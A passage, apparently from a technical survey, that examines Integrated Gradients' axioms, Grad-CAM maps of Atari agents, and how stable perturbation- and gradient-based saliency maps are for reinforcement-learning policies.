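The scores add up to the change in $g$ with both baselines, and changing the baseline reverses the ranking, as it did for perturbation. The scores equal the drops found by replacing one feature at a time, because $g$ is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. The two methods can disagree when features interact. For $f = x_1x_2$ at $(1,1)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$, removing either feature lowers $f$ by 1, so removal gives scores of $(1,1)$, whereas Integrated Gradients gives $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$.

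A computer replaces the integral with an average over $m$ points:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually brought the result within 5 per cent of the exact value, and they advise users to check the sum and add points if it is off. In the example with the zero baseline, 20 points give the shields a score of 2.7 and leave the total 6 per cent short, while 300 points give the shields 2.98. Each point needs a forward and a backward pass, so an accurate map can take as much computation as the 256 runs that Greydanus and colleagues needed for a blur map.

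Because of the distance factor, a pixel that matches the baseline scores zero, whatever the network does with it. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, give the example of a network that recognises a blackbird, explained with a black baseline. In Breakout, where the player knocks bricks out of a wall, the gaps in the wall are black. A policy might well aim for a gap, but with a black baseline the gap's pixels would still score zero.

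### The axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because they didn't trust the available experiments. A popular test alters the pixels with the highest scores and checks whether the output drops, but it could drop merely because the altered image is off-distribution. They found no test that could tell apart a side effect of changing the data, a misbehaving network and a bad attribution method. So they listed properties that any attribution method should have:

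- Sensitivity (a): if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and the outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero score.
- Sensitivity (b), also known as dummy: a feature that never affects the output gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks with the same output for every input get the same scores, however differently they compute it.
- Linearity: the scores for $af_1 + bf_2$ are $a$ times the scores for $f_1$ plus $b$ times the scores for $f_2$.
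- Completeness: the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$.
- Symmetry preservation: if swapping two features never changes the output, and they have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient breaks sensitivity (a), as the shields example shows. LRP and a related method, DeepLIFT, handle flat stretches by using finite differences, but they break implementation invariance. They compute a ratio of differences for each layer and multiply the ratios. The chain rule justifies this for derivatives, but not for finite differences in general, so their scores can differ between two networks that behave identically. This is a defect for explaining policies, because two training runs could in principle produce different weights but the same behaviour.

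Perturbation methods satisfy more of these axioms than their reputation suggests. They satisfy implementation invariance because they only use outputs. The simplest one, which replaces each feature by its baseline value and records the signed drop, also satisfies both sensitivity axioms, linearity and symmetry preservation, which can be checked from the definitions. It fails only completeness. For $x_1x_2$, the drops add up to 2, but the output changed by 1. Squaring the changes, as Greydanus and colleagues do, also breaks linearity.

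### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let $h(t)$ be the output at a fraction $t$ of the way along the line:

$$h(t) = f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)$$

By the chain rule, the rate at which $h$ changes is the sum of each feature's slope times its speed:

$$h'(t) = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')\,\frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + t(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the right-hand side from 0 to 1 gives the sum of all the Integrated Gradients scores. Integrating the left-hand side gives $h(1) - h(0)$, which is $f(x) - f(x')$. So

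$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

Sensitivity (a) also follows. If only one feature differs from the baseline, all the others have a distance of zero and therefore score zero, so that feature receives the whole change. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that this argument relies on the distance factor, and that completeness doesn't generally imply sensitivity (a) for attribution methods.

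The proof assumes that $f$ is smooth, which a ReLU network isn't. The 2017 paper requires only that $f$ be continuous and differentiable almost everywhere. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, show that this isn't enough. Cantor's staircase is continuous and climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. They repair the theorem by requiring that $f$ be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its steepness has an upper limit, and differentiable at almost every point of the path itself. ReLU networks meet the first condition.

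The second condition can fail. The function $\max(x_1,x_2)$ has a fold along the line $x_1 = x_2$, where its partial derivatives don't exist, and the path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ lies entirely on that line. Software breaks the tie by some rule and may assign all the credit to one feature. The scores then still add up to 1, but they differ even though the features are interchangeable. For most real inputs the path presumably crosses folds instead of following them, and then the proof holds.

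### Do the axioms single out one method?

Completeness alone is easy to satisfy, for example by dividing $f(x) - f(x')$ equally among all pixels. The 2017 paper makes the stronger claim that only Integrated Gradients satisfies all the axioms. The argument has two steps, and later papers found a mistake in each.

The first step generalises the straight line to any path $\gamma(t)$ from the baseline to the input. Each path defines a method:

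$$a_i^\gamma = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\gamma(t))}{\partial x_i}\,\gamma_i'(t)\,dt$$

All these path methods satisfy completeness, by essentially the same proof. For $f = x_1x_2$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the score of $x_1$ is the area of the unit square under the path, and the score of $x_2$ is the area above it. The straight line therefore gives each input a score of $1/2$, while a path that goes along the bottom and then up the right side gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1.

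Sundararajan and colleagues stated that path methods are the only ones that satisfy implementation invariance, sensitivity (b), linearity and completeness. They took this from a 2004 theorem by Eric Friedman about dividing a project's cost among its participants. In that setting, serving more demand never lowers the cost, and nobody's share is negative. Neither condition holds for a network, whose output can fall when a pixel gets brighter. Lundstrom and colleagues showed that the theorem therefore doesn't apply to networks, and that the claim is false if each feature can only increase or only decrease along a path, as in Friedman's theorem.

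A path that doubles back gives a counterexample. Suppose the path runs once anticlockwise around the unit square from $(0,0)$, then along the bottom and up the right side to $(1,1)$. For $x_1x_2$, the scores are $-1$ and $2$. They add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method also satisfies the other three axioms. But $x_1$ gets a negative score even though raising it never lowers the output. Lundstrom and colleagues exclude such cases by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity, under which no score may be negative if moving features from the baseline towards the input can never lower the output. They proved that the remaining methods are exactly the one-directional path methods and weighted averages of them.

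The second step, that only the straight path preserves symmetry, is false. The symmetry axiom applies only to features with equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline. Lerma and Lucas built a path that is straight when the values match and curved when they don't, so it never violates the axiom. They call their counterexample artificial and see no reason to abandon straight lines because of it.

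Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, closed this gap with affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a feature's units change in both the input and the baseline, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. Among one-directional path methods, only Integrated Gradients satisfies both this axiom and symmetry preservation. The axiom matters for policies whose inputs have different units, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. The plain gradient violates it, because switching a distance from metres to centimetres divides that feature's score by 100 and can move it down the ranking.

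Their other three characterisations don't assume a path, but use less obvious axioms. One requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this looks more sensible for sharing costs than for explaining networks. Another specifies how to divide credit for a product of powers among the features. For $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a share of 100/101, because $x_1$ accounts for 100 of the product's 101 factors. The Shapley value, an alternative from the same economic literature, gives each feature half. Both answers are defensible, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that a single best method exists.

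Every characterisation takes the baseline as given. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) overstates their limits when it objects that each one "fixes the attribution class and the path in advance", because the result based on proportionality covers all methods that use a baseline and derives the straight path from the axioms.

Despite the theorems, several papers have proposed other paths. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) adapts the path to the network to reduce noise, *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also departs from the straight line, and *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) bends the path to follow causal links between features. All three methods can satisfy completeness, but a method whose path depends on the network generally violates linearity, because the sum of two networks may need a different path from either one.

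### What the axioms leave open

The axioms fix how to divide a total among the features, but not which total to divide. Both rows of the shields and coins table satisfy every axiom, yet they rank the features in opposite orders. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero, such as a black image for a classifier. That advice is hard to follow for a Q-network, because a Q-value of zero means that the expected reward is zero, not that the input contains no information, and nothing in training pushes the output for a black screen toward zero.

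The user also has to choose which output to explain. If the best action in a Seaquest frame has a Q-value of 15 and the same action has a Q-value of 10 on a black screen, completeness requires the scores to sum to 5. That is 125 times the average action gap of 0.04, so nearly all of the map may describe how good the situation is. The user can instead subtract the runner-up's map from the best action's map, which by linearity gives exactly the map for the gap between the two actions.

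No axiom on the list relates the scores of neighbouring inputs, so a method can satisfy all of them and still be unstable. Take $\max(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of $(0,0)$. At $(1.01, 1)$ the first feature is the larger one along the whole path, so Integrated Gradients assigns it the entire score, giving $(1.01, 0)$. At $(1, 1.01)$ the scores are $(0, 1.01)$. The ranking reverses even though the input barely changes and the output stays the same. This example is relevant to policies because the state value of an agent that always takes the best action is the maximum of its Q-values. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that in networks with ReLUs or maximum operations, there may be no limit to how fast the scores change as the input changes.

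Integrated Gradients has a firmer theory than most perturbation scores because it guarantees completeness, but that theory doesn't better justify the choice of baseline, which also caused the problem with perturbation.

### Gradient maps of Atari agents

The main early comparison of gradient methods on policies, *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020), applied the plain gradient, guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM and some combinations to agents for Breakout and Seaquest. It did not test SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. Guided backpropagation is the ordinary backward pass, except that it sets negative gradients to zero at every ReLU to keep only the evidence that a unit responds to. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that it violates sensitivity (a).

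Grad-CAM works on an intermediate layer instead of the pixels. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of small grids $A^k$, or feature maps, each of which records where in the image some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the chosen output $y$ over the $Z$ cells of each grid to get a weight for it, then adds up the weighted grids and keeps the positive part:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Bigr)$$

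The result is a coarse map that the program enlarges to the size of the frame. In the network of Wang and colleagues, an 84 by 84 frame shrinks to 20 by 20 cells after the first convolutional layer and to 7 by 7 after the third, where each cell stands for a block of 12 by 12 pixels, much larger than an Atari ball. This may be why Rosynski and colleagues got their best Grad-CAM maps from the first layer, although it is the furthest from the decision.

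Rosynski and colleagues found the plain gradient too noisy for debugging. Guided backpropagation gave the clearest and most consistent maps from frame to frame. It also exposed programming errors that were not apparent from the game score. One Seaquest agent scored over 3,000 points, about as much as a comparable agent, but its value stream showed strong, chaotic gradients. They traced this to two mistakes in that stream, a wrongly connected layer and a fault in how the two streams merged. In another Seaquest agent, the maps were bright for fish at one depth and almost blank for fish elsewhere. The agent had learned to stay at that depth and shoot whatever appeared to its left or right.

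A variant of Grad-CAM that also discards negative gradients highlighted sensible objects after 325 episodes of training, when 75 per cent of the agent's moves were still random. The agent's learning was not visible in its rewards until about 1,500 episodes.

However, the maps did not explain the agent's choice of action. Grad-CAM can produce a separate map for each action, and Rosynski and colleagues expected it to emphasise the fish the agent was fleeing or chasing. They found no visible link between the highlighted objects and the action taken. They suspect that averaging over the feature maps hides small differences. The small action gap is another possible cause, because maps of two nearly equal Q-values will look alike unless one subtracts them.

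All of these findings come from looking at pictures, without a numerical measure of fidelity. The debugging results are the most convincing, because the errors in the code were real. The preference for guided backpropagation is less convincing, because a clear map may not be faithful. Rosynski and colleagues also concluded that game-playing agents don't seem to be subject to an earlier criticism of guided backpropagation, that it merely traces edges in the image.

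More recent work relies less on single maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds up the scores of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle, and averages the totals over 50 frames. It uses the same frames throughout training, so any change in an object's share must come from the network's weights and not from the object's size, colour or edges. It computes its main maps with LRP and cross-checks them with two gradient methods, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad.

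## Instability near complex decision boundaries

In theory, perturbation scores can become unstable near complex decision boundaries. A deep network's outputs can rise and fall many times over a short distance, so the boundary between two actions can have many folds. A perturbation method computes its scores from the network's outputs at a few points some distance from the frame. If the frame changes slightly, those points move with it and may land on the other side of a fold. The scores can then change a lot even though the agent still chooses the same action.

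*Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) makes almost the same argument about gradient maps. A gradient is perpendicular to the contour lines of the output, so where the contours bend sharply, a tiny change in the input can shift most of the importance from one feature to another. Complex boundaries are therefore a problem for both perturbation and gradient methods, and it isn't obvious which they affect more.

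A decision boundary does little by itself to make explanations unstable, because most methods score changes in Q-values or logits, which don't jump when the preferred action changes. A folded boundary matters because it is a sign that these outputs fluctuate over short distances, though they can fluctuate just as much far from any boundary.

"Instability" also covers several problems. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) distinguishes sensitivity to small changes in the input, to changes in the model, and to the method's settings. Methods that sample at random can also return different maps for the same frame with the same settings.

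### A ripple on a slope

Suppose a policy's preference for one action over another depends on a single feature $x$:

$$h(x) = x + 0.5\sin(10x)$$

The preference rises with a slope of 1 overall, with a ripple on top that repeats every 0.63. The preferred action changes at 0, and also at about 0.41 and 0.49 on either side, so each action has a thin island inside the other's territory. At $x = 0$, a perturbation method lowers the feature by some step and records the drop in $h$:

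| Step back from 0 | Drop in $h$ | Drop per unit of step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.157 | 0.66 | 4.2 |
| 0.471 | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

For a linear function, the last column would be the same in every row. Here, the feature looks very important, irrelevant or moderately important depending on the step. This supports the criticism, because the choice of step greatly affects the result when the boundary is folded but wouldn't if it were straight.

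The gradient doesn't require choosing a step size, but it is more sensitive to the input. It equals $1 + 5\cos(10x)$, which is 6 at $x = 0$ and −4 at $x = 0.314$. Someone looking at the gradient at these two points would draw opposite conclusions about a feature whose overall effect is positive.

With a step of length $\delta$, the drop at any point $x$ is

$$h(x) - h(x-\delta) = \delta + \sin(5\delta)\cos(10x - 5\delta)$$

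The second term comes from the ripple and never exceeds 1 in size for any step length $\delta$. After dividing by $\delta$, the trend contributes 1 and the ripple contributes at most $1/\delta$ in size. The result is between 0.04 and 1.96 for a step of 1, depending on $x$, and within 0.1 of the trend's slope of 1 for a step of 10.

The difference between the families grows if the ripple becomes ten times finer and ten times lower, $0.05\sin(100x)$. The ripple would be hard to see on a graph of $h$, and a step of 1 would give between 0.9 and 1.1 everywhere. The gradient would still swing between −4 and 6, but over a distance of 0.031. Differentiation multiplies a ripple's height by its frequency, while the ripple changes the result of a finite step by at most twice its height.

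A perturbation score is unreliable when the folds are about as wide as its step, and it averages them out when they are much narrower. A gradient method can also average. SmoothGrad, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, turns the slope into $1 + 5e^{-50\sigma^2}\cos(10x)$, which stays between 0.94 and 1.06 when $\sigma = 0.3$. The user then has to choose $\sigma$, just as a perturbation method requires choosing a step. In this example, the size of the neighbourhood that a method examines matters more than whether it uses perturbations or gradients.

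### Is a blur score a derivative?

Greydanus and colleagues concede that gradients have "clear semantics". They link their own score to gradients by treating the blur's effect on the logits as an approximate directional derivative, the rate of change in one chosen direction. If this approximation were accurate, the blur score would share the gradient's exact definition.

Let $\delta$ be the length of the change that the blur makes to the frame and $v$ its direction, so the blurred frame is $x + \delta v$. Suppose the gradient of the output $f$ has Lipschitz constant $L$, which means that moving the input by a distance $t$ changes the gradient by at most $Lt$. The exact change in the output is

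$$f(x+\delta v) - f(x) = \int_0^\delta \nabla f(x+tv)\cdot v\,dt$$

The approximation uses the gradient at the start of the path for the whole path. At distance $t$ this is wrong by at most $Lt$, and integrating the error from 0 to $\delta$ gives

$$\bigl|f(x+\delta v) - f(x) - \delta\,\nabla f(x)\cdot v\bigr| \le \frac{L\delta^2}{2}$$

In the ripple example, $L$ is 50. For the step of 0.157, the derivative predicts a drop of 0.94, and the actual drop is 0.66. For the step of 1, it predicts a drop of 6, and the actual drop is 0.73. The step would have to be shorter than 0.024 to guarantee that the actual drop is within 10 per cent of the predicted one.

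Because the gradient of a ReLU network jumps between linear pieces, no finite $L$ exists and the bound is even less useful. The approximation is exact while the blur stays inside one piece, but its accuracy isn't guaranteed beyond that. A blur that nearly erases a ball probably crosses many pieces. The blur score is better understood as the effect of a finite change, which is also what most people looking at the map want to know.

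The step also has a different length at each location. In the notation used earlier, it is

$$\delta = \lVert M_{ij} \odot (B - I)\rVert$$

which depends on how much the blurred copy $B$ differs from the frame $I$ near that pixel. Greydanus and colleagues call their score proportional to the square of the directional derivative, but the factor is $\delta^2/2$ and so varies across the frame. If an object has a tenth of another's contrast with the background, its step is a tenth as long. Its score is then a hundredth as large even when the policy's directional derivative is the same for both.

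In a flat region the blurred copy equals the original, so $\delta$ is zero and the score is zero whatever the policy does. For example, if an agent moves up only when the sky above it is empty, its choice depends on the sky. But blurring black pixels leaves them black, so the sky gets a score of zero, which is stable but wrong. Dividing by $\delta^2$ would remove the effect of contrast elsewhere, but in a flat region it would mean dividing zero by zero.

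### Limits on how fast scores can change

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove general limits for perturbation scores. Suppose the output never changes by more than $C$ per unit of distance. A ReLU network has such a limit, though it may be large. If a method replaces one feature with a fixed baseline value, the score is the difference between two outputs. When the input moves by a distance $t$, each output changes by at most $Ct$, so the score changes by at most $2Ct$. For a map $a(x)$ of $d$ scores, this gives

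$$\lVert a(x) - a(x')\rVert \le 2C\sqrt{d}\;\lVert x - x'\rVert$$

The same limit holds for Shapley values, and the limit for RISE's average over masks is half as large. The limit also stays the same if the method draws replacement values at random from the data, regardless of which features it keeps and their values. If it instead chooses more realistic replacements that fit the kept features, the guarantee is weaker because $C$ becomes $C + 2BM$. Here $B$ is the largest possible size of the output, and $M$ limits how fast the distribution of plausible replacements changes with the kept features.

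Perturbation methods have the stronger theoretical guarantee on this point, because gradient scores need a stronger assumption. Lin and colleagues point out that gradient scores are guaranteed to change gradually only if the gradient is Lipschitz continuous, which it is not in a ReLU network. In the ripple example, $C$ is 6, so a perturbation score can change by at most 12 per unit of distance, while the gradient changes at a rate of up to 50. With the finer ripple, the limit for perturbation is still 12, but the gradient's maximum rate rises to 500.

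The guarantee is loose, though. The value of $2\sqrt{d}$ is 336 for 28,224 separate pixels and 32 for 256 patches. $C$ is usually impossible to compute exactly for a deep network, and it reflects the steepest place in the input space, including inputs the agent will never meet. Lin and colleagues call their bounds conservative. The theorem also assumes that the method only adds and subtracts outputs, but Greydanus and colleagues square the change, so their score can move faster where the change is already large.

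*Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) relaxes the worst-case assumption by using the probability that the function is smooth between nearby inputs. It derives lower bounds on how often SHAP (a method based on Shapley values), RISE and CXPlain give similar inputs similar explanations.

The limits imply that a smoother network should have more stable maps, and Lin and colleagues tested this on a wine-quality dataset and on handwritten digits. They trained networks with increasing weight decay, a penalty on large weights that tends to lower $C$, and the Shapley-value maps became more stable. They conclude that an attribution's stability depends largely on the model's stability.

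If two networks' outputs never differ by more than $e$, the perturbation maps made by changing each of their $d$ inputs one at a time differ by at most $2e\sqrt{d}$. Gradient maps have no such guarantee. Adding the ripple $0.05\sin(100x)$ to a network changes its output by at most 0.05 and any perturbation score by at most 0.1, but it changes the slope by up to 5. Two training runs could therefore produce nearly identical Q-values but unrelated gradient maps.

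Averaging gradients over noisy copies of an input also limits how quickly the explanation can change. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, study SmoothGrad and a variant of LIME that adds Gaussian noise to the features instead of hiding superpixels. They state that if the gradient's norm is at most $G$ and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, then with unlimited samples both methods' scores change by at most $G/(2\sigma)$ per unit of distance between inputs. This bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels or require a smooth gradient, so it covers ReLU networks.

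The constant in this limit is slightly too small. The ripple $0.5\sin(10x)$ has a steepest slope of $G = 5$, so with noise of $\sigma = 0.1$ the smoothed slope should change at a rate of at most 25. The smoothed slope is $5e^{-0.5}\cos(10x)$, which changes at a rate of up to 30.3. A limit of $G/\sigma$, twice as large, does hold, so more noise still makes the scores more stable and a steeper network makes them less so.

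### Two runs, two maps

LIME draws a new random set of altered images each time it runs, which is why *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* calls it unstable by design. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) describes an earlier test on images in which LIME coloured the same superpixels differently from run to run.

RISE gives different scores to different pixels even for a network that always returns 15, as the calculation with 1,000 masks showed, so complex boundaries don't cause this kind of instability. Halving the scatter takes four times as many masks. Without the correction for how often each pixel was visible, reducing the scatter from 0.47 in that calculation to 0.04, Seaquest's average action gap, would take about 138,000 masks. Fixing the random seed makes two runs agree but doesn't make either more accurate.

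Gradient methods have an advantage because each backward pass yields a number for every pixel, whereas each forward run of a perturbation method yields only one number for all the pixels together. Agarwal and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad needs a number of samples proportional to at most $\ln d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs, while their guarantee for the LIME variant requires a number proportional to $d \ln d$. With 28,224 inputs, the extra factor of $d$ is very large. In their experiments both methods needed far fewer samples than the theory requires, but SmoothGrad still converged faster. Grouping pixels into superpixels or patches helps perturbation methods because it lowers $d$ to a few dozen or a few hundred.

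### Measured instability

The most direct evidence for the criticism comes from Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*. They searched the neighbourhood of an input $x$ for the input $x'$ that maximised

$$\frac{\lVert a(x) - a(x')\rVert}{\lVert x - x'\rVert}$$

where $a(x)$ is the explanation of $x$. For a classifier of handwritten digits, they did this on 100 images and compared LIME, SHAP and occlusion with several methods that pass information backwards through the network. Small changes affected every method, LIME most of all. Even ordinary random noise, which barely changed the classifier's confidence, altered some LIME and occlusion maps dramatically. They concluded that perturbation methods are more prone to instability than gradient methods.

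The stability measure used in this comparison doesn't correct for scale, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten would make it look ten times less stable. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola attribute LIME's poor result to its sparse explanations made of superpixels, and LIME also draws fresh samples for each image, so its result reflects its own settings and randomness as well as the input change. However, they allowed the search only 40 evaluations for LIME and SHAP and 200 for the other methods, so a longer search might have made LIME and SHAP look less stable.

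They found that gradient maps also failed the test. The network classified a photograph of a bull mastiff with probability 0.7308 and a nearly identical image with probability 0.7307, but the plain gradient maps for the two images were very different.

Ghorbani and colleagues studied this more systematically on 512 ImageNet photographs with the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. When they randomly raised or lowered the brightness of every pixel by 8 units, on average fewer than 30 per cent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each method. Deliberate changes disrupted the maps more. In a picture of a trailer truck, they moved the bright part of the map to a cloud above the truck without changing the label. Integrated Gradients was the hardest of the three to disturb, which fits the ripple example because the method averages slopes along a path.

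Counting the top 1,000 pixels exaggerates how different the maps look. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that random changes didn't substantially alter the maps' overall shape, although small areas were sensitive. A person who asks whether a policy depends on the ball would probably get the same answer from both versions, though a program that acts on individual pixel scores might produce different results.

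They also argue that a fragile map doesn't prove that the method is broken. The gradient correctly describes the network's sensitivity at both the original image and the altered one, so if the two maps differ, the sensitivity differs too. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola make a similar point when they ask whether an explanation should be stable if the model isn't. They think the answer depends on the purpose. Someone debugging a network may want to see every artefact that affected the output, but someone who wants to understand the task as well as the network should look for features that matter consistently across nearby inputs.

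Stability is also a poor measure of accuracy. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) applied LIME, SHAP and a third method to logistic regression and naive Bayes, simple models for which one can work out the correct importance scores. LIME was the least stable of the three and the most accurate.

### Do gradients become noise in deep networks?

Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, give a reason to expect fast-changing gradients in deep networks. They built ReLU networks with one input, 200 units per layer and random weights, then computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the slope at one input was almost no help in predicting the slope at the next.

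They then proved that in a plain fully connected network the correlation between the gradients at two inputs falls to $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers. That is 1/16 for four layers, about the depth of a classic Atari network, and about one in 17 million for 24 layers. Skip connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, slow the decay. Residual networks use them throughout, and if they also rescale their activations with batch normalisation, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$.

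This result is limited evidence about trained policies because it describes networks before training, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as training proceeds. The proof also assumes that each input activates half the units in a layer and that only a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, as if a separate coin flip decided whether each unit was active for each input. Two consecutive game frames probably share many more active units, so their gradients should be more alike.

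### Thousands of dimensions and tiny action gaps

In high dimensions, a random step changes a score far less than the worst-case step of the same length, even for a linear score. Let $f(x) = w\cdot x$ over 28,224 inputs. A step of length $\delta$ along $w$ changes $f$ by $\delta\lVert w\rVert$, the most that any step of that length can achieve. A step of the same length in a random direction typically changes $f$ by $\delta\lVert w\rVert/\sqrt{28{,}224}$, or about 1/168 as much.

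A few fixed perturbations can miss the directions in which the network is most sensitive. The blur map of an 80 by 80 frame uses 256 blurs, which together span at most 256 of the frame's 6,400 dimensions. If the most sensitive direction were random with respect to the blurs, typically only a fifth of its length would lie in the space they span. For a linear score, a single backward pass finds this direction exactly.

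The directions that perturbation misses are mostly faint speckle over the whole screen, so ignoring them loses little when checking whether the ball matters. But a blur map is almost no help in finding out whether a tampered camera image could change the agent's action.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the fragility of gradient maps to the same arithmetic. Take a model $S = g(w\cdot x)$ with a curved function $g$. A small change $\eta$ to the input changes every gradient score by the relative amount

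$$\frac{(w\cdot\eta)\,g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}$$

Suppose $w$ has length 1 and all its entries have the same magnitude. If each of the 28,224 inputs may change by at most $\varepsilon$, the worst pattern makes $w\cdot\eta$ equal to $168\varepsilon$, while a random pattern typically makes it about $\varepsilon$. Imperceptible changes to many pixels can therefore add up to a large effect. But all scores change by the same factor, so the ranking of the pixels stays the same. The ranking can change only if the network has at least two units with different weights.

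When the action gap is small, a small change to the frame can change the chosen action. The distance from a frame to the decision boundary is roughly the gap divided by the length of the gap's gradient. For a Seaquest frame with a gap of 0.04, if that length is 1, the boundary is about 0.04 away in the worst direction. If the change is spread evenly over all inputs, each input changes by about a sixteenth of one of the 256 brightness levels. In a random direction, the boundary is 168 times as far away, or about ten brightness levels per input.

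If a method always explains the agent's chosen action, its map is unstable wherever a tiny change in the input can switch that action. In the invented Seaquest frame, blurring the enemy lowered only the best action's Q-value. If an invisible change raises the runner-up's Q-value from 14.96 to 15.01, just above the best action's 15.00, the agent switches to the runner-up. The enemy's score then falls from 0.05 to zero, although the enemy affects both Q-values exactly as before. A gradient map of the chosen action's Q-value would change abruptly for the same reason. A map of the difference between two named actions' Q-values avoids this problem, because swapping the actions only reverses the signs.

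### Unstable directions in Atari policies

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs* (Korkmaz, 2022) looks for highly sensitive directions in trained agents. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal model of an environment such as a game.) In that paper, a direction counts as highly sensitive if a small change along it greatly lowers the agent's total reward, while a random change of the same size hardly affects the reward. Directions computed in one state often lowered the reward in other states of the same game too, and in several cases in other games.

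The paper also covers the linear case, where each action's score is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the actions' weights aren't too similar, shifting every observation in the direction of one action's weights raises that action's score faster than the others. The agent switches to that action once the shift is large enough to close the action gap, so a smaller shift is enough when the gap is small.

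Korkmaz's 2024 paper measures how these directions change. For each state $s_i$ that the agent visits in ten episodes, it computes the direction $g_i$ in which the probability of the preferred action falls fastest relative to its current value. It then finds the single direction that best matches all of them, which is the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of

$$\mathcal{L}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^{\top}$$

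To compare an original set of states $S$ with another set $S'$, let $G_S$ and $G_{S'}$ be their main directions. The paper computes

$$\Lambda(S',S) = \frac{G_{S'}^{\top}\,\mathcal{L}(S)\,G_{S'}}{G_S^{\top}\,\mathcal{L}(S)\,G_S}$$

This is 1 if the new main direction captures as much of the original sensitivity as the old one did, and 0 if it captures none. The agents were double DQNs with the two-stream network of Wang and colleagues:

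| Observations | Freeway | BankHeist | RoadRunner | Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second run, unchanged | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.49 |
| Brightness and contrast changed | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.49 |
| Blurred | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

Two ordinary runs have almost the same main direction in Freeway, but in Pong a second ordinary run halves the quotient. Blurring lowers the quotient sharply in every game, although Korkmaz describes the blurring as imperceptible.

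These numbers measure the policy's sensitivity, not the error of a saliency map, and Korkmaz blurred whole observations while the agent played, rather than one patch at a time. The results still suggest that a policy may respond differently to a blurred frame than to the original, which matters when judging whether such frames are valid tests.

The results are more informative about gradient maps. The direction $g_i$ is the negative gradient of the log-probability of the preferred action, so a drop in the quotient means the dominant pattern in those gradients has changed. In that sense, the paper that most directly supports the claim about complex boundaries in deep policies provides evidence of unstable gradients.

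Training a policy to resist adversarial changes doesn't reliably make its explanations stable. Korkmaz tested agents trained with a penalty for changing their preferred action after small changes to the input. These agents' sensitive directions moved to other parts of the screen. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the length of the gradient also varied much more from state to state than in ordinary agents. An explanation map from such an agent might be steady for most of a game and then change suddenly within a few frames.

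### Guarantees and repairs

Some recent work certifies parts of a map instead of whole methods. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, add Gaussian noise to an image many times, compute a map for each noisy copy and mark the top $K$ per cent of its pixels. A pixel receives a certificate if it is on the same side of that cut in more than a share $\tau$ of the copies. Its status then can't change under any alteration of the image shorter than

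$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$$

where $\sigma$ is the noise level and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Because the method estimates the shares by sampling, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence.

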